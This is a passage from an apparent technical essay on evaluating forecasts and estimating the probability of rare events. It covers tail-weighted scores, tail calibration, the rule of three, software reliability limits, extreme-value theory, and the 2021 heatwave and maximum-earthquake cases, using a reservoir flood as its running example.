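Lower scores are better, so the extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. This reversal is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When μ determines the outcome almost completely, the correct forecaster also scores best on the largest outcomes.

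Counting only outcomes above a threshold multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, and the product is no longer proper. If g is the true density, the forecast with the best expected score has a density proportional to w(y)g(y), so it puts all of its probability above the threshold. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* describes the same incentive to predict disaster, since nobody checks the forecast if the disaster does not occur.

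The problem also arises with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. One model, whose parameters and volatility could change over time, predicted growth best overall but did worse than a simpler baseline when they counted only the weakest quarters. When they counted only high inflation values, all four models appeared to predict inflation a year ahead better than in the current quarter.

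Scoring every case avoids the bias that comes from selecting cases by what happened. Selecting them by their forecast doesn't cause this bias, because events that a good forecast gives a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to forecasts of record-breaking weather.

At the reservoir, scoring every day removes the reward for exaggeration but penalises overestimating the probability of an outburst flood much more than underestimating it. Suppose a cautious engineer gives the flood a probability of 1 in 100 per day, a hundred times too high. On the day of a flood, this forecast would score 4.6 nats better than the true one. Over every day in ten years, it would score an expected 35 nats worse than the true model. A model whose probability is a hundred times too low would score only 1.3 nats worse.

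### Threshold-weighted scores

There is a way to emphasise the tail and keep a score proper, which is to put the weight inside the score, on the values being forecast, instead of on the outcomes. For the CRPS this gives

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

When w(z) is 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, only the part of the forecast above r affects the score. Days without extreme events still count, because on those days the score penalizes forecasts that put too much probability above r. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score again ranked the extremist last, although the correct and uninformed forecasters were almost level.

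The log score has a similar variant, the censored likelihood score. For the same choice of w, and with f as the density of the forecast,

$$\text{CSL}(F,y) = \begin{cases} -\log f(y) & \text{if } y \ge r \\ -\log F(r) & \text{if } y < r \end{cases}$$

A day below the threshold r affects the score only through the forecast probability of staying below r. Neither score can distinguish two forecasts that differ only below r, so the analyst needs an ordinary score to compare them.

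Without observations above the threshold, both scores depend only on how much probability each forecast put there, and the forecast that put the least there scores best, even if it put none. Suppose the engineers set r at 20 million cubic metres and use a record with no floods. On the censored likelihood score, the wrong flood model again beats the true one by about 0.36 nats.

Lerch and colleagues observed this in simulation. They drew samples of 100 from a distribution with a heavy right tail and compared two forecasts, a normal distribution and an even mixture of that normal and the true distribution. The mixture is the better forecast, but as they raised the threshold, tests based on the weighted scores favored it less and less often, and tests based on the two scores above increasingly favored the normal.

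Weighting is unlikely to help much, for a theoretical reason. The difference in log score between two fully specified models is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a test based on this ratio is at least as likely to detect that the second model is true as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. So no score, weighted or not, can separate the two flood models more reliably than the log score does.

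### Tail calibration

A score shows whether one forecast did better than another. A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies that follow. The standard check, which Säilynoja and colleagues apply to plots, is whether the proportions F(y) are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A forecast can pass this check even when its tail is wrong. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) construct a forecaster who errs upwards half the time and downwards the other half. The errors cancel over all cases, so the forecasts look calibrated, but they do not cancel in the tail. Allen and colleagues also extend the result of Brehmer and Strokorb to prove that combining several proper scores does not solve the problem.

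They therefore test the tail separately, in two parts. The first is how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t, compared with how often the forecasts implied they would:

$$\text{occurrence ratio} = \frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-F_i(t)\big)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts understate the risk. The second part is how far the outcomes go beyond the threshold once they have crossed it. For each outcome above t, the analyst calculates where it falls in the part of the forecast distribution above t:

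$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}$$

These values should also be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold in the limit as t rises towards the largest possible outcome. Both are needed because a model can predict the right number of floods but get their sizes wrong. If the forecast is the same every day, as at the reservoir, the occurrence ratio alone is enough in the limit.

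Allen and colleagues tried this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They adjusted a weather model's output using either a logistic distribution or a generalised extreme value distribution, which is designed for maxima. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, so an ordinary comparison would have slightly favoured it. But its tails were too light, and at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres it failed the tests of both frequency and severity, with p-values of effectively zero.

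The other version did much better but did not pass every test. At 15 millimetres, its p-value was 0.83 for severity and 0.04 for frequency. These tests assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for rain at neighbouring stations on the same day.

Ordinary training does not ensure calibration in the tail, so *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss. The penalty needs extreme cases in the training data, just as the diagnostic needs them in the test data.

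The rainfall study had plenty of data beyond its highest threshold. About 0.5% of past measurements exceeded it, which suggests roughly 400 cases. The analyst has to choose a threshold high enough to represent the tail and low enough to leave data beyond it, and no such threshold exists for the reservoir flood that matters. Lowering the threshold to 8 million cubic metres would give the engineers some data, but only on rain and snowmelt.

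The fitted model implies 0.0075 days above 20 million in ten years, so one outburst flood in the record would make the occurrence ratio about 130. If the record contains no outburst flood, the ratio is 0 for every model that gives such a day any probability, including the fitted model and the true one, and there are no values of z to examine.

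## How much data a rare event needs

Inventing more checks would not help the engineers much, because a simple limit applies to every test that uses only the record. The limit would still apply if they chose another threshold, trained a neural network to tell the real record from simulated ones, or ran every method at once.

### A limit on every test

Let P be the model's distribution for one observation. Suppose that the true process follows P except that, with probability e, something else happens, which has a distribution R. The true distribution is then a mixture:

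$$Q = (1-e)\,P + e\,R$$

An observation from Q comes from R with probability e and from P otherwise. The probability that all n independent observations come from P is (1 − e)ⁿ. In that case the data are an ordinary sample from P and contain no evidence of the error.

A test is any rule that looks at the data and either raises an alarm or does not. Suppose that it raises a false alarm with probability α when the model is true. On records without a trace, it must raise the alarm equally often, because these are samples from P. On all other records, the most it can do is raise the alarm every time. So the probability of detecting the error has a ceiling:

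$$\text{power} \le (1-e)^n\,\alpha + 1-(1-e)^n$$

For the natural dam, e is 1 in 10,000 and n is 3,650. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the ceiling is 0.69 × 0.05 + 0.31, or 34%. A crude rule reaches this ceiling by raising the alarm if any day brings 50 million cubic metres and otherwise raising it at random 5% of the time. The random alarms don't depend on whether the lake exists, so the engineers' real chance of finding it is still 31%.

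The ceiling is even lower for an error that barely violates the specification. The table compares the natural dam with a process that would overtop the dam in 0.1% of years.

| Length of record | Highest power, natural dam (3.6% a year) | Highest power, process at the limit (0.1% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 6% |
| 50 years | 85% | 10% |
| 100 years | 98% | 14% |
| 1,000 years | over 99.9% | 65% |

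A Bayesian engineer does no better. If they give the lake a 10% probability before seeing the data, they should still give it about 7% after ten years without a flood, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by only 0.69.

As with predictive checks, the ceiling holds only if the lake leaves ordinary inflow unchanged.

### The rule of three

If the record contains no flood, the engineers can still ask how frequent floods might be. The usual answer is a 95% upper confidence bound, which is the daily probability p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

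$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,650 days it gives 0.0008 a day, or about 26% a year, which is some 260 times the limit in the specification. (The 95% describes how often the method works over many records. It is not the probability that this particular bound is right.)

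To support a claim of 1 in 1,000,000 a day, the engineers would need three million days without a flood, or about 8,200 years. Supporting the specification itself would take about 3,000 years without a flood, or 4,700 if one flood occurred in that time. Even the evidence from the American River, which goes back to the year 650, could only support an upper bound of roughly 0.2% a year on the probability of an event absent from it.

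### Software and driverless cars

Engineers of safety-critical software reached the same limit decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini's main example in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) is the requirement that a civil airliner suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. They don't think this is excessive, because for one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft it amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

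In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for this. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies, and that one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

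They also considered whether the history of debugging could shorten the wait. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell roughly exponentially as bugs were removed, from 98% after the first to 0.08% after the sixth. Nobody could know in advance whether that trend would continue. If it did, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

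Littlewood and Strigini put the point in Bayesian terms. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, and the observer began with no view about its failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

$$\Pr(\text{no failure for another } t \mid \text{none in } t_0) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

There is thus an even chance of a failure within the next t₀ hours. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure. The same formula would give the reservoir a 9% chance of a flood in the year after ten clean ones. An observer can claim more from the same data only by starting with strong beliefs. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who can test for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must more or less believe that figure before testing.

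*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. It used the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least this safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. A driverless fleet will have some fatal crashes, though, and estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

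Injuries are much easier to study. Drivers and their passengers suffer about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths before the cars go on sale.

These results have mostly stood up. Eighteen years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that its basic message was still valid, while requirements had become harder to meet. Regulators wanted the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. For a newer reactor design the figure was once in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Readers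 had commonly thought they were setting a fixed numerical limit.

There is some disagreement about how often the evidence will suffice. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of software, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

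The calculation for cars assumes that the car and the way people use it do not change, as Strigini notes in a defence of the RAND argument quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. This assumption works against the manufacturer, because miles driven by last year's software count fully as evidence for this year's version only if the new version is no worse, and a bug fix can introduce a new bug.

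Faster computers have reduced the time that testing takes. Butler and Finelli had already noted that slow systems are an exception to their rule. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their extreme target takes only about 1.3 years. The reservoir AI might be such a system. If it sets the gates once a day, a computer testing at the same speed could run it through 8,200 years of decisions in three and a half days.

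But the simulated inflows would come from the fitted model, which does not include a lake, and the valley still produces only one real inflow a day. Littlewood and Strigini argued more generally in 2011 that once simulated tests are easy to run, the remaining doubt is about the test equipment and the method for judging whether an answer is correct.

### Averages that no sample can test

The rule of three works because the reservoir's specification concerns a probability. If a specification instead limited an average, such as the expected cost of flood damage per day, even a very long record might not show whether the reservoir meets it.

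Suppose that each day a scheme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £9,999 and otherwise earns £1. Its true average is exactly zero, but in 69% of ten-year records, every day shows a £1 gain. The t-test, the standard test for an average, compares the observed mean with the observed variation. Those records have no variation, so the result is apparent certainty that the scheme makes money. A test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has a rate of at least 69%.

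Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no better test avoids this problem. Their result, as restated in Chen's (2023) *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, applies to any family of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a test of whether the mean equals m₀ has a false-alarm rate of at most α for every distribution in the family with that mean, then its chance of detecting any other mean is also at most α. The test is therefore no better than raising an alarm at random with probability α.

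The proof uses the lopsided coin again. Let F have a mean m different from m₀, and let π be the probability that the test raises an alarm on n observations from F. Mix in a small share 1/j of another distribution H:

$$G = \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{j}\Big)F + \tfrac{1}{j}H, \qquad \text{mean of } H = m + j\,(m_0-m)$$

This choice of H makes the mean of G exactly m₀, so the test may raise an alarm on samples from G with probability at most α. But with probability (1 − 1/j)ⁿ, a sample from G is simply a sample from F, and therefore

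$$\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{j}\Big)^{n}\pi \le \alpha$$

As j grows, the first factor approaches 1, which leaves π ≤ α. The hidden part becomes rarer and more extreme, so it can shift the average by any amount while becoming less likely to appear in the data. The theorem also rules out useful confidence bounds. Chen's notes cover quantities that can't be negative, such as damage, for which no finite sample gives a nontrivial upper bound on the mean without further restrictions.

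A cap on daily damage is one sufficient restriction. If damage can never exceed B on any day and the record contains no damage, the rule of three bounds the average at about 3B/n, where n is the number of days. With B at £1 billion and ten years of data, the bound is about £820,000 a day, which is loose but finite. The cap has to come from outside the record, for example from a survey of what stands downstream. A probability always has a cap, because it is the average of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't.

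### The probability of everything unseen

So far, the engineers have had a particular event in mind, but they might prefer to know the probability of meeting anything new. They can estimate it with the Good–Turing method, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good.

Suppose the engineers label each day by what produced the inflow, for instance rain, snowmelt, or rain falling on snow. If N₁ is the number of labels that occur exactly once in n days, the estimated probability that the next day brings a label not yet in the record is

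$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

The reasoning resembles leave-one-out cross-validation. Take one day out of the record and look for its label among the others. It will be missing only if that label occurred once. So N₁ of the n days would have been new to somebody who had seen all the rest. In expectation this is exact. If label k has true probability p_k, then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

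and the right-hand side is the expected total probability of all labels still unseen after n − 1 days.

Suppose the record contains one day when an ice jam broke up, one when a landslide held back the river, and no other label that appears only once. Then N₁ is 2, and the estimated chance of something new is 0.00055 a day, or 18% a year. If the engineers treated every novelty as a possible disaster, their estimate would be 180 times the 0.1% limit. Even if only one label appeared exactly once, they would need a 1,000-year record to bring the estimate down to the limit.

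The estimate is right on average over many records, but it can be badly wrong for a single record. If a record contains no flood and every label in it is common, the estimate is zero, even though the lake could still flood the valley below. A proper bound must therefore add a margin for sampling error.

The more serious limitation is that the estimate doesn't depend on how much harm each cause does. A day when dust from a distant desert discoloured the water would raise N₁ as much as a day when debris buried the gates. Multiplying the estimate by the worst possible damage gives an upper limit on the expected harm from new causes, but this again requires the cap B on damage, which must now cover events that nobody has imagined.

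The estimate also depends on how the engineers label the days. If they recorded every inflow to the nearest litre, almost every day would be unique and the estimate would be close to 1. If they gave every day the same label, the estimate would be zero. Like the other results here, the estimate assumes that the future comes from the same process as the past.

### What assumptions buy

The limits above apply to conclusions drawn from the record alone. An analyst who also assumes something about the structure of the problem can learn much more, even about rare events that have not been observed, for example by assuming a shape for the tail or by breaking a failure into parts that are common enough to measure.

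Butler and Finelli examine one such assumption, that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Three teams each write a version, and the system uses the majority output, so it fails only when at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million, which is easy to measure. If the versions fail independently, two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, a rate too low for anyone to establish by testing the whole system. Without independence, the same measurements are consistent with any failure probability from zero up to about 1% an hour.

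Data can show that the independence assumption is false when failures are common. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and coincident failures occurred far more often than independence predicts. But testing is unlikely to reveal the error at the very low failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independence predicts about 3 joint failures in 10 billion hours, while the true rate is 1 in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would go on believing the system was over 300 times safer than it is. Butler and Finelli write that in such experiments "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

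Pooling data from many rivers allows extrapolation in a similar way, if all the valleys have the same flood probability. Three hundred valleys with ten flood-free years each provide 3,000 valley-years, just enough for the rule of three to support the 0.1% limit. But if one valley has a lake above it and the others are safe, the pooled record still has a 69% chance of containing no floods, even though the valley with the lake has a 3.6% chance of a flood every year. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same weakness in arguments from a company's past successes, since the new product may differ from the old ones in important ways. Even if the products are alike, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees ten successes out of ten should be only 92% confident that the next will succeed.

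Some assumptions have better support than others. Engineers understand how stress breaks steel, so they can test a steel gate under heavier loads than it will meet in use and infer that it will hold under ordinary ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and seldom from too much of one identifiable stress. They also concluded that mathematical proof would still depend on a model of the world even with better techniques.

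Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that targets such as one failure per billion demands require both testing and a nearly complete understanding of how a system works. They consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning at present and regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative. They would rather surround the AI with simpler components that engineers can understand.

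In a companion paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on the record of aviation. They attribute no accident of a modern aircraft to a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, and trace the failures instead to requirements that did not cover some hazard. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find that guaranteed safe AI, with its world model, specification and verifier, addresses three. One of the missing steps is hazard analysis, the search for circumstances that could lead to harm. In the reservoir example, this is the step most likely to lead someone to check for a lake up the valley.

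## Extrapolating tails with extreme-value theory

The reservoir engineers estimated the probability of a 20-million day from a curve fitted mostly to ordinary days. Extreme-value theory, the standard way to estimate events rarer than any on record, uses only the largest observations and replaces the guess about the curve's shape with a theorem about maxima.

### The limit theorem

Averages of many independent observations tend towards a normal distribution, almost whatever the observations look like. Maxima have a similar property. Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, and suppose that some rescaling (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ settles down to a limiting distribution as n grows. Unless that limit is a single point, it must be a generalised extreme-value (GEV) distribution:

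$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The location μ sets the centre, the scale σ sets the spread, and the shape ξ determines the tail:

- If ξ is above 0, the tail is heavy. Probabilities fall as a power of x, and there is no upper limit.
- If ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/σ)) and the tail falls exponentially.
- If ξ is below 0, the tail stops at μ − σ/ξ, and anything larger has probability zero.

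The shape ξ is the extreme value index, which no score can elicit, so analysts have to estimate it by assuming the GEV family.

A companion theorem covers observations above a high threshold u. Their distribution is approximately a generalised Pareto distribution with the same ξ:

$$H(x) = 1-\left(1+\frac{\xi(x-u)}{\sigma_*}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad \sigma_* = \sigma+\xi(u-\mu)$$

### Reading off a return level

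With block maxima, the analyst takes the largest value in each year and finds the μ, σ and ξ that make those values most probable. The T-year return level is the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T:

$$z_T = \mu+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(-\ln\left(1-\tfrac1T\right)\right)^{-\xi}-1\right]$$

With threshold exceedances, the analyst fits the Pareto distribution to every value above u. If there are λ such values a year on average, the return level is

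$$z_T = u+\frac{\sigma_*}{\xi}\left[(\lambda T)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

This version uses more of the data, since a year with three extreme storms contributes all three. But the analyst has to choose the threshold and avoid counting one storm several times. Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, applied both versions to nearly 13,000 years of simulated rainfall and got almost identical return levels for return periods longer than about six years.

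The yearly maximum of the reservoir's ordinary inflows closely follows a GEV distribution with μ = 8.0 million cubic metres, σ = 1.3 million cubic metres and ξ = 0.07. Only ξ changes in the table.

| Shape ξ | 10-year level (million m³) | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | Yearly chance of more than 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 10.9 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 0.01% |
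| 0.07 | 11.2 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 0.08% |
| 0.2 | 11.7 | 17.8 | 27.4 | 0.5% |

The ten-year levels are within 13% of one another, but the chance of exceeding 20 million ranges from zero to five times the limit in the specification. Ten years of data are not enough to tell which row is right. With k exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, so with only ten or so days above 8 million, the standard error would be about 0.3.

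### When the method works

The method assumes that all the extremes come from one stable process. Climate scientists relax this assumption slightly by letting μ rise with global temperature. The method also assumes that the blocks are long enough, or the threshold high enough, for the limit to be a good approximation.

Block maxima can converge very slowly to their limiting distribution. For the engineers' lognormal model, the limit has ξ = 0, but yearly maxima fit best with ξ near 0.07, and even maxima over million-year blocks would give about 0.06. Setting ξ to 0 would underestimate the chance of exceeding 20 million by a factor of eight.

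Extreme-value theory works well when both assumptions hold and the record is long. Patel and Schneider simulated an ocean-covered planet with a stable climate and pooled equivalent locations to obtain 12,896 years of data, which they cut into short records and fitted separately. For rainfall at about 40 degrees latitude, ten-year records usually gave return levels that were too low. The middle half of the estimates of the 1,000-year level spanned 28.6 mm with ten-year records, 12.8 mm with thirty-year records and 6.8 mm with hundred-year records.

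*Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) reports that generalized extreme value (GEV) distributions fitted yearly extremes reasonably well at most locations. The median estimate was nearly unbiased once records reached 30 to 50 years, though an estimate from a single record of that length could still be off by about 20%.

Estimating temperature extremes takes longer records than estimating rainfall extremes because temperature usually has a bounded tail. A short record seldom includes values near the bound, so the fitted bound tends to be too low. When a thirty-year record gives ξ = −0.6, Patel and Schneider suggest also considering values up to about −0.3.

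### The heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021 a heatwave struck the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over a region that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The highest regional average before 2021 was 34.0 °C, and in 2021 it reached 39.7 °C.

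They fitted a GEV distribution to the yearly maxima up to 2020, with μ rising in line with global temperature. The distribution described those years "very well", with a shape parameter of about −0.4 and an upper bound of 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The temperature observed in the heatwave was more than 4 °C above that bound, so the model gave the event a probability of zero.

Philip and colleagues then tried two other ways of treating the event:

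| Treatment of 2021 | Shape ξ | Return period of the heatwave |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the fit | −0.4 | Infinite |
| Left out, but the upper bound must exceed 39.7 °C | −0.2 | At least 10,000 years |
| Included in the fit | −0.2 | About 1,000 years, and probably over 100 |

They say none of these is fully satisfying. They used the estimate of 1,000 years, which assumes that the heatwave came from the same process as earlier ones and was extremely bad luck. They also suggest that climate feedbacks may have amplified the heat. In that case, the 2021 heatwave would not belong to the "same population" as earlier ones, and the method should not be expected to work. Including the event gives a usable estimate, but this was impossible before it happened.

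### Attempts to repair the fit

Short records caused part of the failure. Zeder (2023), in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, tested the usual method on climate simulations and artificial data, and found that it generally underestimates high return levels when records are short. This bias has grown in recent decades as the climate has warmed. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023), in *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?*, add that Bayesian fitting only partly reduces the bias, and that the usual symmetric confidence intervals misrepresent the uncertainty.

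Another part of the problem was that analysts had treated each weather station separately. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, fitted four models to records from 438 stations for 1950 to 2020, then counted how many stations exceeded their estimated upper bound in 2021. Over 38% did when each station was fitted separately with greenhouse gases as the only outside influence. Adding drought, El Niño and urban growth reduced the share to 28%. It fell to 10.3% when the model pooled climate information from nearby stations, and to 3.4% when the model also allowed for one heatwave hitting many stations at once.

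This is an improvement, but Zhang and colleagues designed the models after the heatwave, to see whether better statistics could have anticipated it. Checking that an event falls below a model's upper bound is also a weak test, because any event will pass if the bound is high enough. At many coastal stations, the improved models' upper bounds were finite but very large.

*Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (Risser, 2024) reports a broader test on 7,992 stations around the world, with 1,545 exceptional temperatures withheld from the fitting. Methods that used neighbouring stations accounted for 69.5% more of the "impossible" temperatures than the traditional method. Pooling stations helps because neighbouring places experience the same kinds of heatwave, and some will have had a worse one.

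*Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) instead replaces the sharp bound with a smoother tail and reports better forecasts of extreme heat and sea levels. But *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), an engineering study of the French power system, still describes the fitted bound as the "maximal possible temperature".

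Scientists have not settled whether the heatwave was a tail event or a new regime. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier analysis found that adding 2021 made the GEV distribution fit poorly at many stations, which suggests a different process. But *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) notes that past heatwaves had similar ingredients, several of which were exceptionally strong in 2021. *How unexpected was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave?* (McKinnon and Simpson, 2022) found that a climate model could produce equally extreme events, though rarely.

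### The largest possible earthquake

Seismologists face the same problem with upper bounds. In many regions, the number of earthquakes falls about tenfold with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A standard model, the truncated Gutenberg–Richter law, follows this pattern up to a maximum magnitude M, which engineers and insurers want to know, and assigns zero probability to anything larger.

Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011), in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude*, argue that an earthquake catalogue cannot provide it. The likelihood function shows why. If a catalogue has n earthquakes above magnitude m₀, and the numbers fall tenfold per step, then for any M at or above the largest recorded magnitude

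$$L(M) \propto \left(1-10^{-(M-m_0)}\right)^{-n}$$

Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, the largest of magnitude 8.0. A model with a maximum magnitude of 8 has 2.7 times the likelihood of a model with no maximum, and a model with a maximum of 9 has 1.1 times the likelihood. The data therefore hardly distinguish a maximum of 9 from no maximum.

This causes problems for every kind of interval. The likelihood never falls to zero as M increases, so a flat prior on all values of M gives a posterior with infinite total weight. Capping M makes the total finite, but the cap then determines the upper limit. In the example, the 95% upper limit is about 9.9 with a cap of 10 and 11.8 with a cap of 12. Holschneider and colleagues call such intervals "essentially meaningless". They add that a more informative prior hardly helps, because only an extreme event would change that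 prior.

Confidence intervals are no better, because they have a positive probability of being infinite. If the true maximum in the example were 9, about 94% of catalogues of this size would give a 95% interval with no upper limit.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of about magnitude 9 struck off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan. Official hazard assessments had assumed a maximum there of about magnitude 8, which releases roughly a thirtieth of the energy. The historical record alone could not have justified that maximum. If a region averages one earthquake of magnitude 8 or more per century, and those of magnitude 9 or more are ten times rarer, there is a 90% chance that a century of records will contain no earthquake of magnitude 9 or more.

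Some researchers still try to estimate M. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) applies newer methods for truncated tails to Groningen, the Dutch region where gas extraction has caused earthquakes. *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?* (2014) examines whether a test could at least reject one proposed value in favour of another, given that catalogues constrain M poorly. Such a test needs a large catalogue. If the true maximum is 9, a catalogue of 100 earthquakes above magnitude 5 has only a 9% chance of including one above 8.

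Holschneider and colleagues prefer to estimate the largest earthquake to expect within a given period, for which exact confidence intervals are straightforward. They also suggest physical models of particular faults. Estimating the maximum over a fixed period suits the reservoir too, because its specification limits a yearly probability.

### Two causes in one tail

Even a perfect fit to ordinary inflows would not help the engineers find the natural dam. Suppose they somehow learned the exact distribution of yearly maxima from rain and snowmelt, G(x), with μ = 8.0, σ = 1.3 and ξ = 0.07. It would give a 50-million day a probability of about 5 in 100 million per year, against the true 3.6%. For x between 20 and 50 million, the true distribution of the yearly maximum is

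$$\Pr(\text{yearly maximum} \le x) = G(x)\times 0.9999^{365} \approx 0.964\,G(x)$$

The second factor depends on the ridge of debris, and G contains no information about the ridge. The fitted 100-year flood is 15 million cubic metres, but the true level is 50 million for any return period from about 28 years to many thousands.

The limit theorem still holds in this example, because each day's inflow is an independent draw from one unchanging mixture of ordinary days and outburst floods. But the limit describes blocks long enough for outburst floods to dominate the maxima, and 96% of one-year blocks contain no outburst floods. Blocks would have to be 82 years long for 95% of them to contain at least one.

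A single curve also fails if the record does contain a flood from the lake. Suppose the record has nine typical yearly maxima from rain and snowmelt, and one year in which the lake released 50 million cubic metres. Fitting one GEV distribution by L-moments, a common method for short records, gives ξ of about 0.8 and a 1,000-year flood of roughly 350 million cubic metres, seven times what the lake releases.

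Hydrologists can avoid this by fitting each cause separately and multiplying the distributions. The Army Corps procedure for hurricane floods is based on this idea. But if the reservoir had one outburst flood in ten years, the 95% interval for the frequency of such floods would still run from about once in 400 years to once in two years.

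## Averaging models when none of them is true

No single curve describes both the ordinary floods and the lake, so the reservoir engineers could keep several models, give each a weight, and average the predictions. A model that includes the lake would then have some influence on the average even if they thought a lake unlikely. Its influence would depend on how they set the weights, and the main methods for setting them rest on different assumptions about whether the true model is among the candidates.

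### Whether the list contains the truth

The statisticians Bernardo and Smith distinguished three settings, in which M stands for the list of candidate models:

- **M-closed:** the true model is on the list, but the analyst doesn't know which one it is.
- **M-complete:** a true model exists and the analyst can conceive of it, but it is off the list, perhaps because it is too hard to compute with.
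- **M-open:** the true model is off the list and nobody can write it down, for lack of time, knowledge or computing power.

Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, use M-open more strictly, for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model.

If one of the engineers' models includes the lake and is right in every other respect, their problem is M-closed. If they know about the ridge but their simulation of it is too slow for the verifier to use, the problem is M-complete. If nobody has checked what is up the valley, it is M-open. The engineers can't determine which case applies from a flood-free record.

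### Bayesian model averaging

The standard Bayesian method treats the identity of the true model as one more unknown. For K models M₁ to M_K and a future outcome ỹ, the averaged prediction is

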